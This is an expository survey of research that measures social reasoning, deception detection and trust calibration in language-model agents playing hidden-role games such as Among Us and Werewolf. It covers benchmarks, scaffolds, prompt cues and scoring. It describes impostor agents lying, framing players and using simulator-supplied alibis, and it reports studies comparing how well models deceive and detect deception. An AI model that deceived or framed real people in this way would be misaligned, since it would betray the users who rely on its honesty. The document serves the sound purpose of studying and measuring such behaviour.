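# Measuring social reasoning and trust calibration in language-model agents with hidden-role voting games

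## What hidden-role voting games are and what they are meant to measure

In a hidden-role voting game, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them and vote them out. Mafia, Werewolf and Among Us are the best-known examples, and players usually call the genre social deduction. Here, members of the secret minority are impostors and members of the majority are crewmates, terms from Among Us that suit the whole genre. The impostors generally know who is on which side, while each crewmate knows only its own role at the start.

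Since 2023, researchers have had language models play hidden-role voting games, at first to see whether the models could play them and more recently to measure how well they judge the other players. The software assigns and records the roles, so researchers can check every vote, and every trust score an agent gives another player, against the players' actual roles.

### A seven-player game from start to finish

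*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) treats five crewmates and two impostors as the hardest of four line-ups in a benchmark built on Among Us. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same line-up for its matches between models. Mirakhor's rules stay close to the original game and are a good general example.

The software assigns roles at random and tells each impostor who the other one is. A crewmate learns its own role, its list of tasks and, in most versions, how many impostors there are. Everyone then moves around a map of 14 rooms, seeing only the players in the same room. A crewmate must stay in place for the two or three turns a task takes. Impostors have no real tasks, but they can pretend to do one, which looks identical to an onlooker. They can also kill a crewmate in the same room, after which they must wait three turns before killing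 again, and move between rooms through vents that crewmates cannot use. Werewolf and Mafia replace all this with a "night", when the other players shut their eyes while the impostors agree on a victim, so the others have much less evidence to work from.

A meeting starts when a player reports a body or presses an emergency button. The living players talk for three rounds and then vote simultaneously, each naming a player or choosing to skip. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and if no player has a plurality, nobody leaves. Some versions then announce whether the ejected player was an impostor, and others keep it secret. An announcement gives the crewmates one certain fact, which they can use to reconsider everything that players said for or against the ejected player.

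Crewmates win by ejecting both impostors or by finishing all the tasks. Impostors win once there are at least as many of them as living crewmates, because the crewmates can then no longer outvote them. Impostors also win if time runs out before the tasks are finished, which happens after 40 turns in Mirakhor's seven-player game.

Five crewmates against two impostors is a smaller advantage than it seems, because one mistaken vote can leave the crewmates a single kill from losing. Suppose the impostors kill one crewmate, leaving four against two, and the players then vote out another crewmate by mistake. That leaves three against two, and the next kill ends the game. If they had voted out an impostor instead, the remaining impostor would have had to get rid of three of the four crewmates to win.

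### The same two sides under other names

| Game | Crewmates | Impostors | What the players vote on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | villagers, and helpers such as the seer | werewolves | whom to eliminate |
| Mafia | villagers or townsfolk | mafiosi | whom to eliminate |
| Among Us | Crewmates | Impostors | whom to eject |
| The Traitors | Faithfuls | Traitors | whom to banish |
| Avalon | the good side, including Merlin | the evil side, including the Assassin | whether to send a proposed team on a mission |
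| Secret Hitler | liberals | fascists, one of whom is Hitler | whether to accept a proposed government |

The mapping is not perfect, because many versions give a few crewmates private information. The seer in Werewolf learns one player's role each night, and Merlin in Avalon knows some or all of the evil players from the start. Impostors also do not always know each other. In a seven-player game of Secret Hitler, the player with the Hitler card does not know who the other fascists are.

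The last column matters more for measurement. A vote to eject names one player, so a researcher can mark it right or wrong by checking whether that player is an impostor. In Avalon, no player leaves the game, and a vote against a team of three shows only that the voter dislikes something about the team. Such a vote carries information about trust, but a researcher cannot mark it right or wrong as simply.

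### Why researchers seat language models in these games

A language-model agent is a language model combined with a program that lets it play the game. At each turn, the program sends the model a prompt, which is text containing all the information the model has about the current game, and converts the model's written reply into a move. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, every player in an Among Us game runs on the model Llama 3.2. The prompt lists the agent's secret role, the players and tasks it can see, and the legal actions. The model replies with a short memory of recent events, a passage of reasoning and one action. Seven agents can run on the same model and still have different information, because each gets its own prompt.

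Researchers know every player's true role in these games, so they can check an agent's judgments against it, which is rarely possible in social situations outside a game. Each player sees little of the evidence and must rely partly on what others say, though some of them have good reason to lie. When two players contradict each other, an agent must also decide whom to believe. In *WOLF*, a benchmark based on Werewolf, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) complain that most tests of deception instead ask a model to classify fixed text, which leaves out opponents who adapt and suspicion that builds over several rounds.

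In games with a map, the program also logs where every player was, so a researcher can check alibis. *QUACK* (2026) tests three models that process images as well as text, and checks every claim they make in discussion against the log. Even the strongest agent got 15.1% of its checkable claims about places wrong, and 11.5% of accusations had no support in the log. A false statement in these games is therefore not necessarily a lie, and a crewmate that notices one may have found an impostor or another crewmate that made a mistake.

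### Social reasoning, theory of mind and trust

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) defines social reasoning as inferring unobservable beliefs and intentions from partial observations of other agents. Theory of mind is the narrower ability to represent what somebody else knows, believes or wants, including where they are mistaken. *AMONGAGENTS* (Chi, Mao and Tang, 2024) describes a scenario that calls for both, in which a crewmate sees another player commit a murder. The questions are whether the witness then treats that player as an impostor, and whether the killer changes its behaviour after realising it was seen. The witness needs only to have seen the killing and to know the rules, while the killer has to reason about what the witness believes.

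A correct vote is weak evidence of theory of mind, because an agent can often reach it by noting who stood near the body. Tests of theory of mind need situations where that shortcut fails, or a direct question about what another player believes.

Studies of these games use "trust" in both an everyday and a numerical sense. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) define trusting other players as believing that they share your goals and will act accordingly. They inferred trust from what agents said and recorded who showed trust in whom in a seven-by-seven table. Shindo and colleagues have each agent, at every vote, give every other living player a trust score between 0 and 1, which represents its belief that the player is a crewmate. Suspicion is one minus that score. In *WOLF*, suspicion applies to a statement and is the listener's estimate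 of how likely the speaker is to be deceiving. Crewmates sometimes deceive and impostors sometimes tell the truth, so a suspicion score that is right about a player's role can be wrong about a particular statement.

"Calibrated trust" is ambiguous. In ordinary speech, people with well-calibrated trust trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't. In statistics, calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies. For example, about 60% of the players to whom an agent gives a trust score of 0.6 should turn out to be crewmates.

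An agent can be calibrated in either sense while failing the other. At the start of the seven-player game, a crewmate faces six other players, two of them impostors, so the base rate of impostors is one third. An agent that gives everyone a trust score of two thirds is perfectly calibrated in the statistical sense, but its scores give it no basis for choosing whom to vote for. An agent that gives every crewmate 0.6 and every impostor 0.4 never confuses the two sides, which is what the everyday sense requires. Its scores are still badly calibrated statistically, because all of the players it rates at 0.6 are crewmates, when only 60% should be. The ability to tell the sides apart is called discrimination, and a good evaluation has to measure it separately from calibration.

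### Catching impostors and being one

An agent can be good at detecting lies without being good at lying. A crewmate has to draw conclusions from other players' behaviour, while an impostor has to keep a false story consistent and act on what others believe. The final score may not reflect either ability. Mirakhor points out that an impostor can win without deceiving anyone by staying out of sight until time runs out, and that crewmates can eject an impostor by a lucky vote.

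How easily a win rate can be interpreted depends on which models play each other. In self-play, one model plays both the crewmates and the impostors. If the crewmates win 30% of the games, the impostors win the other 70%, and we can't tell whether the model is bad at detecting impostors or good at deceiving crewmates. In cross-play, one model plays the crewmates and another plays the impostors. Shindo and colleagues ran all 30 such pairings of six models, which shows how the same crewmates fare against different opponents.

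Self-play can also create a correlation between unrelated skills. Across 21 models playing against themselves, Mirakhor found that the better a model was at detecting impostors, the worse its own impostors did at staying viable (a correlation of −0.62). Some of this correlation would appear even if there were no trade-off between the two skills, because the impostors of a model that detects well must hide from crewmates who are better at detecting them.

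The evidence is mixed on whether models are better at deceiving or at detecting deception. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), a paper named after the game, tested 18 models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, were comparatively much better at producing deception than at detecting it. Mirakhor found that detection improved with a model's capacity while deception did not. Both results may hold, because the first compares models by training method and the second by capacity. Neither supports combining deception and detection into a single score for "social intelligence".

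### From counting wins to recording beliefs

Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student at Moscow State University, created Mafia in 1986. Andrew Plotkin gave it the werewolf theme in 1997, and Among Us moved the idea to a spaceship in 2018. Before language models were good enough to play Werewolf, other programs played it, mostly using fixed rules or templates for what to say.

In 2023, Xu and colleagues ran one of the first studies that let language models talk freely in Werewolf. Seven GPT-3.5 agents played two werewolves, two villagers, a seer, a guard and a witch. The researchers did not retrain the model, but gave each agent a prompt with the rules, recent and important messages, the agent's own summary of the situation, and advice drawn from earlier games. To test the advice, they gave it only to the villagers' side and recorded wins and game length over 50 games per condition. Advice from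 10 or 20 earlier games helped, but there was no clear trend with more. Fifty games is a small sample, because a win rate near one half then has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The werewolves got no advice and were meant to be a fixed baseline, but they changed how often they disguised themselves when the villagers' play changed, so the win rate did not measure the villagers' side alone.

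In 2024, Chi and colleagues tested language-model agents in Among Us, and their results show especially clearly how a win rate can hide what produced the wins. Adding a planner, a component that lets an agent recall its earlier plans, raised the crewmates' win rate from 30% to 65% in games between language models. The whole gain came from finishing tasks, which won 50% of games with the planner and 15% without it. Crewmates won by voting out the impostors in 15% of games in both cases, so the higher win rate is not evidence that the planner made them better at identifying impostors. When all the players acted at random, 40% of games ended with the impostors voted out, but this is not a fair comparison, because random crewmates never finished their tasks, which left more time for a vote to end the game.

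Studies from 2025 and 2026 still count wins but also record much more about each game. Fu, in *Who's the Impostor?*, analysed votes in 90,720 games of a four-player word game, where three agents share a secret word and the fourth has a related one. Models that detected the impostor more accurately tended to do better overall (a correlation of about 0.61), but with so few models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in six. Agarwal and colleagues had every listener rate every statement in 100 games of Werewolf. The werewolves won 70 of those games, and the ratings may help explain why: average suspicion was 53% for werewolves and 61% for the doctor, a crewmate whose job is to protect others. However, the doctor's figure is based on only 39 statements, and the table containing it covers only 324, far fewer than the 7,320 that Agarwal and colleagues report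 for the whole study.

Mirakhor goes furthest in this direction, asking agents in more than 8,700 games what they believe about the others' roles before and after each discussion. Comparing the answers shows whether the discussion changed the agents' beliefs and whether it made them more accurate.

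## Designing the game: what players can observe and which skills are held constant

A game's designer decides what evidence a crewmate has, which limits how well it can vote. Some games let players watch each other move but include almost no conversation, some include only conversation, and some include both. The designer also decides which other skills a player needs, such as finding a route across a map or remembering where it was ten turns ago. An agent without one of those skills can vote badly for reasons unrelated to how well it judges other players.

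### Movement with little or no talk

SocialGrid, a benchmark by Shindo and colleagues, is close to a game of pure observation. Its default map has four rooms of 10 by 10 tiles, connected by doors, and the seven players start at random positions. Each agent sees up to four tiles in every direction, shown as text characters in which "#" is a wall and "P" is a player. At each step it chooses one action, such as moving, turning, opening a door or working on a task, and impostors can also kill. A crewmate has three tasks, which take 3, 8 and 13 actions at the right spot. The game lasts at most 2,500 steps.

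Players vote when somebody reports a body or presses the emergency button, and also every 200 steps. At each vote, an agent writes its reasoning, names a target or skips, and states its trust scores. The fixed schedule produces plenty of data but also makes agents vote when they have seen very little. Shindo and colleagues sorted 64,184 crewmate votes by the reasoning given. In 15.7%, the agent admitted having no evidence or voting arbitrarily, and only 12.5% cited something concrete, such as seeing a kill.

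It is unclear whether the agents also talk. In the main text, Shindo and colleagues write that the game has no discussions, and they list discussion phases as future work. But in an appendix, they write that every living agent makes a statement in its own defence during the vote, and that researchers can use these statements to study persuasion. The required voting output has no field for a public message, but the voting prompt lists false accusations as a sign of guilt, which is useful only if agents can read each other's accusations. If the statements go only into the log, SocialGrid tests inference from movement. If the other players read them before voting, it also tests inference from one short round of speech, and the near-chance voting that Shindo and colleagues report is a failure at both.

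On the first reading, being persuasive gives a model no advantage, so the game isolates the ability to infer intentions from actions. The game also leaves out nearly everything people mean by lying. An impostor can hide, fake a task or kill out of sight, but it never has to give a consistent story under questioning.

### Speech without a record to check it against

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a nine-player version of Werewolf with three werewolves, a seer, a witch, a hunter and three ordinary villagers. Everybody learns who died and who voted for whom. The witch also learns whom the werewolves attacked and may save that player or poison another. An ordinary villager has only the public record and what other players say. If two players claim to be the seer, the villager must decide which claim is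 more believable.

This design isolates players' ability to assess testimony by noticing inconsistencies, asking who benefits from a claim and remembering who defended whom. Players don't move around a map, so they have no alibis to check, and on the first day the villagers may have little evidence except tone. The LessWrong post *carrot parsnip a social deduction game for llm evals* proposes an even simpler game, in which four "Carrots" and one "Parsnip" talk for three rounds. A game this small is cheap to run, and few skills besides conversation can confound the result.

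The Impostor Game, Fu's four-player game, uses words instead of a story. The agents describe their words and then vote on who has the odd one. If three players had "coffee" and one had "tea", for example, "people drink it in the morning" would fit both words, while "it comes from beans" would fit only "coffee". The 90,720 games cover nine models and five modes, and were enough for Fu to detect that speaking in the middle or late lowered an impostor's chance of winning by 1.11 percentage points.

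Impostors won between 27.8% and 69.0% of games. If a single vote ejected one of the four players at random, the impostor would survive 75% of the time, so even the 69.0% rate suggests that players voted somewhat better than chance. However, the game may measure verbal skill as much as social reasoning. A strange description can come from an unusual association as easily as from having a different word, and players have no history of each other's actions to help them tell which. Fu also found that agents did worse in the team-aware mode than in the team-blind one, even though they had more information in the team-aware mode.

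Word games also depend on discretion, a separate skill from detection. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) ran ten models through 22 games, six with hidden roles. In Chameleon and Spyfall, where one side must keep a word or a location secret, half of the models gave the secret away. A crewmate that reveals the word can lose the game for its side even if it has identified the impostor.

### Speech against a movement log

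Mirakhor's benchmark, AmongUs-X, combines the two kinds of evidence. When a player says "I was in Admin", other players may have visited that room, and the simulator has a record of who was there. Mirakhor argues that Mafia, Werewolf, Avalon and Secret Hitler lack this connection between language and physical events. In AmongUs-X, a listener can catch a lie by comparing a claim with its own observations, and a researcher can check whether the listener had the evidence to do so.

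Agents use both their own observations and testimony when they have them. *QUACK*, whose agents see pictures of a ten-room map, traces the source of every accusation. The speaker's own observations supported 45.0% of accusations, and earlier testimony in the same meeting supported 43.4%. A game with only movement or only talk would remove the basis for almost half of the accusations.

Combining the two requires more skills from agents. A crewmate that forgets where it was will contradict the log and look like a liar. A text log also leaves things out. *Lies We Can See* (2026) argues that text-only games exclude deception through physical action, visual perception and spatial behaviour. It uses agents that process images in MineAmongUs, where verbal deception happens only in meetings and non-verbal deception only in the task phase. The claim is slightly too strong for AmongUs-X, where impostors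 can fake tasks and escape through vents. But fake tasks in that game look identical to real ones, so an onlooker cannot spot a badly faked one.

| Game | Crewmates and impostors | Evidence available to players | Talk before a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialGrid | 5 and 2 | movements and bodies within four tiles | none, or one statement each |
| Werewolf, as in Gao and colleagues | 6 and 3 | deaths, votes, speeches, private role powers | speeches in turn |
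| The Impostor Game | 3 and 1 | descriptions of a secret word | a description from each player |
| AmongUs-X | 4 or 5, and 1 or 2 | players and events in the same room, speeches | three rounds |
| *QUACK* | 5 and 1 | images of the current room, arrivals and departures, speeches | a fixed number of rounds |

Small differences in rules can change which behaviour wins. If time runs out before the crewmates have finished, the impostors win in SocialGrid and AmongUs-X, but in *QUACK* the crewmates win if at least one of them is still alive. An impostor can therefore win the first two games by hiding, but has to kill to win *QUACK*.

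### How many impostors

A second impostor makes the game much harder for the crewmates even if nobody reasons. Suppose there are no tasks, every vote ejects a random player, and the impostors kill one crewmate between votes. With four crewmates and two impostors, the first vote has a one in three chance of ejecting an impostor. If it does, the next kill leaves three crewmates and one impostor, and the second vote has a one in four chance of ejecting that impostor. If either vote ejects a crewmate, the impostors win with the next kill. The crewmates therefore win one game in twelve, or about 8%.

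The middle columns below show the same calculation for all four AmongUs-X line-ups. The last column shows the share of games Mirakhor's crewmates won in self-play, out of 480 per line-up.

| Crewmates and impostors | Blind votes, vote first | Blind votes, kill first | Crewmate wins in AmongUs-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 47% | 25% | 93.5% |
| 5 and 1 | 38% | 47% | 92.3% |
| 4 and 2 | 8% | 13% | 45.6% |
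| 5 and 2 | 23% | 8% | 65.2% |

When one of six players changes sides, blind crewmates' chance of winning falls from 38% to 8% or from 47% to 13%. Mirakhor attributes the fall in crewmate wins in real games to two impostors covering for each other, but some of it probably comes from the change in numbers. The results of the real games also don't support calling five against two the hardest line-up, since crewmates won less often with four against two. The blind figures are not forecasts for AmongUs-X, where crewmates can also win through tasks and there may be several kills between meetings.

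In large groups, impostors can be a much smaller share of the players. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (2026) draws on Braverman, Etesami and Mossel's result that a fair game of Mafia needs a number of impostors on the order of the square root of the number of players, so quadrupling the players roughly doubles the impostors needed. The 2026 study's games range from 8 players with 2 impostors to 100 players with 7, and its 16-player games have one to five impostors.

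The number of impostors also affects what a researcher can observe. With one impostor, the first correct ejection wins the game, so nobody has to use what it reveals. With two, play continues, so crewmates can look back at who defended the ejected player, and the surviving impostor has to explain any defense it gave.

### Playing with and without discussion

Comparing games with and without discussion shows only its net effect on the win rate, because silence stops crewmates from sharing what they saw and also stops impostors from misleading them. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* notes that researchers usually report the gain over a silent game without placing either result on a common scale. In the seven-player game above, crewmates who vote first and choose at random win 23% of the time. If silent agents won 10% and talking agents 23%, discussion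 would look valuable, although the talking agents would be doing no better than random voters. The study therefore uses Migdał's exact results for Mafia without information as a baseline for both conditions.

Mirakhor's method of asking agents for their beliefs before and after each discussion does not change the game's balance, but it cannot show how agents would have played if they had known there would be no discussion.

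### Keeping hidden roles out of the prompt

An agent with the list of roles in its prompt could detect impostors perfectly without any social reasoning. Telling the agent to ignore the list would be weak protection, so Gao and colleagues use code to withhold it. Only the game engine stores the true roles. Before each decision, a separate component builds the agent's context from the public history, the agent's private events, the players' public status (such as who is alive), and the actions the agent may take. The program converts this context to plain text data before passing it on, so the agent gets no reference it could follow to the engine's internal objects.

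Private information can also leak into the public transcript. A werewolf's reply may contain its reasoning as well as its speech, and printing all of it would expose the werewolf. In the system by Gao and colleagues, one step extracts the intended action, another removes or rejects text that reveals roles or looks like private reasoning, and a third checks the action against the rules.

Seating can give roles away too, for example if the program always puts the impostors in the first seats. He et al. shuffle the seats in every game. A simple test for leaks is to ask crewmates whom they suspect before anything has happened. If, across many games, they identify impostors more often than the base rate predicts, they must be getting information from somewhere other than play.

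### SocialGrid's Planning Oracle

Many models get lost in SocialGrid. They open and close the same door, walk back and forth or stop acting. Shindo and colleagues therefore offer an optional Planning Oracle, which uses the A* shortest-path algorithm to find routes around obstacles. In its "easy" mode, which they use for all assisted experiments, the prompt includes the best next action for reaching each task. A harder mode describes the predicted outcomes of actions and leaves the agent to reason about the route, and the hardest mode gives no help.

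The Oracle raised task completion on smaller maps from under 20% to between 60% and 80%. Voting accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that getting lost was not the main reason agents failed to find impostors. Shindo and colleagues ran only three games for each model and map, so the evidence from varying the map is weaker than the number of conditions suggests.

The Oracle helps both sides navigate, but for impostors it also computes a path to every visible crewmate. Shindo and colleagues found that this assistance gave impostors an advantage. The Oracle therefore removes one confound from the study of votes but adds another to the win rate. AmongUs-X reduces navigation errors more simply by letting agents move directly between adjacent rooms, with no tiles to cross.

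### AmongUs-X's scaffold, piece by piece

A scaffold is software that supplies a model with memory, hints, checks or structure. Mirakhor built one after finding four recurring failures in earlier simulators, including the one by Chi and colleagues. Agents mentioned rooms they had never visited, said they had seen things they had only heard about, confessed to kills and copied earlier speakers.

The first piece is a memory ledger, a form of at most 80 words that the agent fills in after every action turn. A crewmate records its room and companions, the rooms it has visited since the last meeting, its suspicions, its current task and any crimes it witnessed. An impostor replaces the last entry with a plan, which includes its alibi, the player it wants to frame and its next victim. The simulator stores the form and includes it in later prompts.

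The simulator also separates what an agent saw from what it heard. "Hard Memory" lists the agent's rooms, its companions and the crimes it witnessed, all taken from the game log. "Social Memory" contains the meeting transcript, with every statement marked as unverified. An agent may claim to have been in a room, or to have seen somebody there, only if the room is in its Hard Memory. It may deny that another player was in a room only if the agent itself was there at the relevant time.

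During meetings, the simulator uses a contradiction table to check claims about locations against the log. If a player claims to have been in Admin at a certain time, the simulator adds "LIE DETECTED", "CONFIRMED" or nothing to the listeners' prompts.

The simulator prepares lies for impostors. After a kill, it chooses an alibi in a non-adjacent room that contains one of the impostor's fake tasks. For each meeting, it also offers three strategies: use a safe alibi, frame a particular crewmate, or claim that the victim was alive somewhere else shortly before the kill. The model chooses one and decides how to defend its story.

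A speech validator then scores each statement before the other players can read it. For example, mentioning a kill that the speaker witnessed earns 20 points, and a verifiable alibi earns 12. A claim about a room the speaker never visited loses 100 points, and an impostor's confession or a reference to the game's internal clock loses 50. The simulator rejects a statement with a negative total and prompts the speaker for another. If two more attempts also fail, it accepts the highest-scoring of the three, even though that statement breaks a rule.

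The meeting has three stages. Players first report facts without accusing anyone, then compare testimonies and answer questions, and finally announce how they intend to vote. The simulator also gives each speaker a part based on its evidence. For instance, a player who saw a crime is the "Prosecutor", and an accused player who did not see its accuser commit a crime is the "Defender".

### What the ablations show

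In Mirakhor's comparison of memory systems, the hallucination rate was 59.8% with no memory, 64.5% with free-form summaries and 7.8% with the full system, so free-form summaries were no better than no memory. Mirakhor credits the ledger with the improvement, but the full system also includes the validator, which discards statements about rooms the speaker never visited. In a separate ablation that removed only the validator, the share of crewmates' statements containing hallucinations rose from 7.8% to 26.3%. If the two experiments are comparable, the validator accounts for roughly a third of the 57-percentage-point difference between free-form summaries and the full system.

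The validator also raised the share of impostor statements that gave a deceptive alibi from 17.8% to 54.6%. Among crewmates, it reduced repetition of earlier speakers from 24.9% to 8.4% and hearsay presented as first-hand observation from 2.8% to 0.4%.

The effect of the debate protocol is harder to establish, because Mirakhor's text and figure give different numbers. According to the text, removing the three stages lowers "ejection accuracy" from 76.2% to 54.5%. The figure shows "ejection success" falling from 40.2% to 33.3%, while the share of skips rises from 37.3% to 47.3%. Ejection accuracy and ejection success could be different measures, such as the share of ejections that remove an impostor and the share of meetings that eject one.

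The arithmetic does not support that explanation, at least if a skip means a meeting in which nobody leaves. With the protocol, players would then eject somebody in 62.7% of meetings and an impostor in 40.2%, so 64% of ejections would be correct. Without it, they would eject somebody in 52.7% of meetings and an impostor in 33.3%, so 63% would be correct. On this reading, structured debate makes players more willing to eject somebody but hardly better at choosing whom. The figures in the text instead imply a large improvement in accuracy, so the protocol's effect on accuracy remains uncertain.

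### What the scaffold does for the players

Mirakhor describes these components as controls that standardise what agents have to work with, without training the model or revealing hidden roles. There is a good case for such controls, because if an impostor loses by confessing to a kill, the game provides little evidence about whether other agents would have believed a competent lie. Similarly, when the others eject a crewmate after it misremembers its own route, it remains unclear whether they would have believed an accurate account.

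But showing "LIE DETECTED" leaves the listener with less to work out. If it means only that a claim contradicts what the listener saw, the simulator has made a comparison that the listener should have made. If the simulator uses the full log, it also gives the listener information that may not have been available to any player. The table does not name the speaker's role in either case, but false claims about places can reveal it indirectly.

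The validator makes this clue much stronger because it heavily penalises crewmates for claiming to have been in rooms they never visited, which filters out such claims. As published, the rule would also block the false alibis that the simulator supplies to impostors, so the program presumably exempts these alibis.

The ablation figures allow a rough estimate of the effect if we assume that all seven players in a five-against-two game speak equally often and that the contradiction table flags every crewmate hallucination and every deceptive alibi. Without the validator, impostors would make about 21% of the statements the table flags, less than their 29% share of the players. With the validator, they would make about 74%. A flagged contradiction would change from useless for finding impostors to a strong clue, even though no model had become better at social reasoning.

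This affects how to read Mirakhor's finding that, for all 21 models, discussion increased suspicion of impostors on average. The models may be poor liars, or the simulator may be exposing their lies. The labels evidently don't settle every meeting, since ejection success in the figure is only 40.2%. Running the same games without the contradiction table would show how much of the suspicion comes from the table.

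The menu of lies similarly changes what the deception scores mean. They measure how well a model chooses and delivers a prepared story, with little need to invent one. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* covers 1,100 games, in which deception was mostly equivocation rather than outright lies. Deception increased under social pressure but rarely improved win rates. A benchmark that supplies lies can test whether listeners would believe them, but not how often a model would lie without help.

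The same scaffold helps some models more than others. The validator rejected a statement and triggered a retry on roughly 6–9% of meeting turns, mostly because small models claimed to have seen events in rooms they had not visited and reasoning models mentioned the game's clock. Models that rarely make these mistakes gain little from the validator, so it can narrow real differences between models.

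It can also be hard to tell why a scaffold works. Gao and colleagues added a program that tracks the probability of each player's role and gives these estimates to the agents. In 200 pairs of games with matching random seeds, the villagers' side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0%. Yet the agents seldom acted in line with the estimates, and giving them only to the werewolves helped the villagers' side more than giving them only to the villagers' side. Gao and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to the content of the estimates.

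*QUACK* instead checks players' claims after the game, so the verdicts cannot affect the vote. A language model extracts the factual claims from each speech, and a program checks them against the log. The program distinguishes, for example, a false claim from a description of the right activity in the wrong room. However, hallucinations still influence the game, and a model may still lose because it has a bad memory. Running both the assisted and unassisted versions would help separate the two abilities by showing how the agent's performance changes when the program handles some of the work.

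### Cues planted by prompts

A game's prompt can suggest answers to players even without an elaborate scaffold. SocialGrid's voting prompt lists closeness to dead bodies, erratic movement and false accusations as suspicious behaviour. Shindo and colleagues classify 62.8% of crewmate votes as relying on weak heuristics, a category that includes erratic movement and closeness to a body. They conclude that the models rely on superficial cues, but the prompt may have led the models to use them.

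Erratic movement is an especially poor cue in a game where honest agents often get lost. The word "erratic" was the most common of the patterns Shindo and colleagues searched for, with 13,761 occurrences. They report this as 67.8% of votes, but it would be only 15% of the 92,342 votes the table is supposed to cover. The table's percentages imply a total of about 20,300 votes instead. The cue was clearly popular, but its true frequency is uncertain.

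Instructions also affect the results for impostors. Shindo and colleagues report that impostors never voted against their partners in 28,158 votes, and they treat this as successful coordination. However, the impostor prompt names the partners and tells agents to avoid voting against them, so the result shows that the models can follow that instruction. Testing whether they would protect a partner on their own would require a prompt without it.

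The trust scale contains another hint, because the prompt by Shindo and colleagues describes 0.5 as uncertainty. A crewmate that knows only the line-up should answer two thirds, so an agent that follows the scale literally and answers 0.5 will look too suspicious.

AmongUs-X has similar cues in its memory ledger, where crewmates rate others on the consistency of their routes, their progress with tasks and their closeness to bodies. The ledger may help an agent organise its evidence, but the agent also learns from it which evidence to look for.

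Researchers can test for planted cues by changing only the wording of a prompt. In SocialGrid, one version of the voting prompt could mention erratic movement, another could mention standing still, and a third could give no examples. If the agents' stated reasons changed with the examples, the prompt would be supplying at least some of the heuristics that Shindo and colleagues attribute to the models.

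## Scoring votes: detection accuracy and its chance level

Detection accuracy is the share of a crewmate's votes that name an impostor. Shindo and colleagues calculate it for each crewmate as follows:

detection accuracy = votes for an impostor ÷ votes for any player

Skipped votes count in neither the numerator nor the denominator of detection accuracy. A crewmate that skips the vote in two of five meetings, votes for an impostor once and for other crewmates twice has a detection accuracy of one third. Impostors' votes don't count, because impostors already know who is on which side.

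The formula leaves some choices open. In their analysis of 270 Werewolf games, He and colleagues count a vote for a dead player as wrong, so a model that forgets who is alive can score lower than one that picks living players at random. They also pool the votes of ordinary villagers with those of the seer, so high accuracy for the whole side may partly reflect what the seer learned from the game engine.

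Mirakhor defines "detection accuracy" differently, as the mean squared gap between an agent's stated probabilities and the players' true roles, and "detection skill" as one minus this gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection skill of 0.857 therefore does not mean that 86% of its votes were right. At the start of a game, an agent that knew only the line-up and stated the base rate for every player would score between 0.76 and 0.84, depending on the line-up.

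### A chance level that moves

If a crewmate votes at random for one of the other living players, its chance of being right is the number of living impostors divided by the number of those players. With five crewmates and two impostors, that is 2/6. After one crewmate dies it is 2/5, and after two it is 2/4. The chance goes no higher while both impostors are alive, because a third death would leave two crewmates against two impostors and end the game. Ejecting an impostor lowers it.

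| Living crewmates | Chance level with two impostors | Chance level with one impostor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 2 | game over | 50.0% |

Suppose a game has three meetings, the impostors kill one crewmate between consecutive meetings, and nobody is ejected. Every living crewmate votes at random. The five votes at the first meeting yield 5 × 2/6 = 1.67 expected hits, the four at the second yield 4 × 2/5 = 1.60, and the three at the third yield 3 × 2/4 = 1.50. That makes 4.77 expected hits in 12 votes, or 39.7%. These random voters would seem to have some skill at finding impostors if their accuracy were compared with a fixed chance level of 33.3%.

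Shindo and colleagues use the fixed 33% chance level and acknowledge that the true level rises as crewmates die. They argue that most votes happen early, and that a low baseline strengthens their negative result because the models fail to beat even that. The second argument works only if accuracy is below 33%. If accuracy is 38%, for example, whether the models look better or worse than chance depends on the baseline.

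Their vote counts allow a rough check of the first argument. In the league, where different models played each side, crewmates cast 64,184 votes for players and impostors cast 28,158, a ratio of 2.28 to 1. If both impostors were always alive and the two sides skipped equally often, an average of about 4.6 crewmates were alive at each vote, which would put the chance level at about 36%. Most votes do seem to have come early, but the fixed baseline is probably still a few points too low.

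He et al. instead calculate the chance level from the players alive at each vote. In their six-player version of Werewolf, with two werewolves, it averages 39% for GPT-5-mini and 43% for the three smallest Qwen models. The difference probably arises because GPT-5-mini's villagers eject werewolves more often, so the next random vote is less likely to hit one. Each model's accuracy therefore needs to be compared with its own chance level, even when the rules are the same.

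The same problem affects comparisons between groups of games. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) tests a program that predicts the mafia players from game transcripts. It was right 52.27% of the time on games between language models and 58.62% on games between people, a difference of 6.35 points. But in one million simulated trials, random predictions were right 37.77% of the time for the language-model games and 40.29% for the human games, because the numbers of players differed. Subtracting these chance levels reduces the difference to 3.8 points. Language models may still be harder to catch than people, but about 40% of the raw difference came from the chance level.

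In the four-player word game by Fu, the chance level stays at one third because each crewmate chooses among three others. In games with several meetings, a researcher can add up the chance levels of all the votes and subtract the total from the number of hits. In the three-meeting example, the expected number of hits by chance is 4.77, so crewmates who scored 6 would be 1.23 hits, or about 10 percentage points, above chance.

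### Skipped votes

Because the formula leaves out skips, agents can raise their accuracy by voting only when they are sure. Suppose one of five crewmates sees a kill before the first meeting and the other four know nothing. If the witness votes for the killer and the others skip, detection accuracy is 100%. If the other four vote at random instead, expected accuracy is 47% (1 + 4 × 2/6 = 2.33 hits out of 5), even though the agents have the same information.

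Dividing by all opportunities to vote, including skips, creates the opposite problem. The cautious group now scores 20% and the group that guesses still scores 47%, so guessing looks like skill. Reporting detection accuracy together with the share of opportunities in which agents voted for a player shows the difference, since the cautious group voted in 20% of its opportunities and the guessing group voted in all of them.

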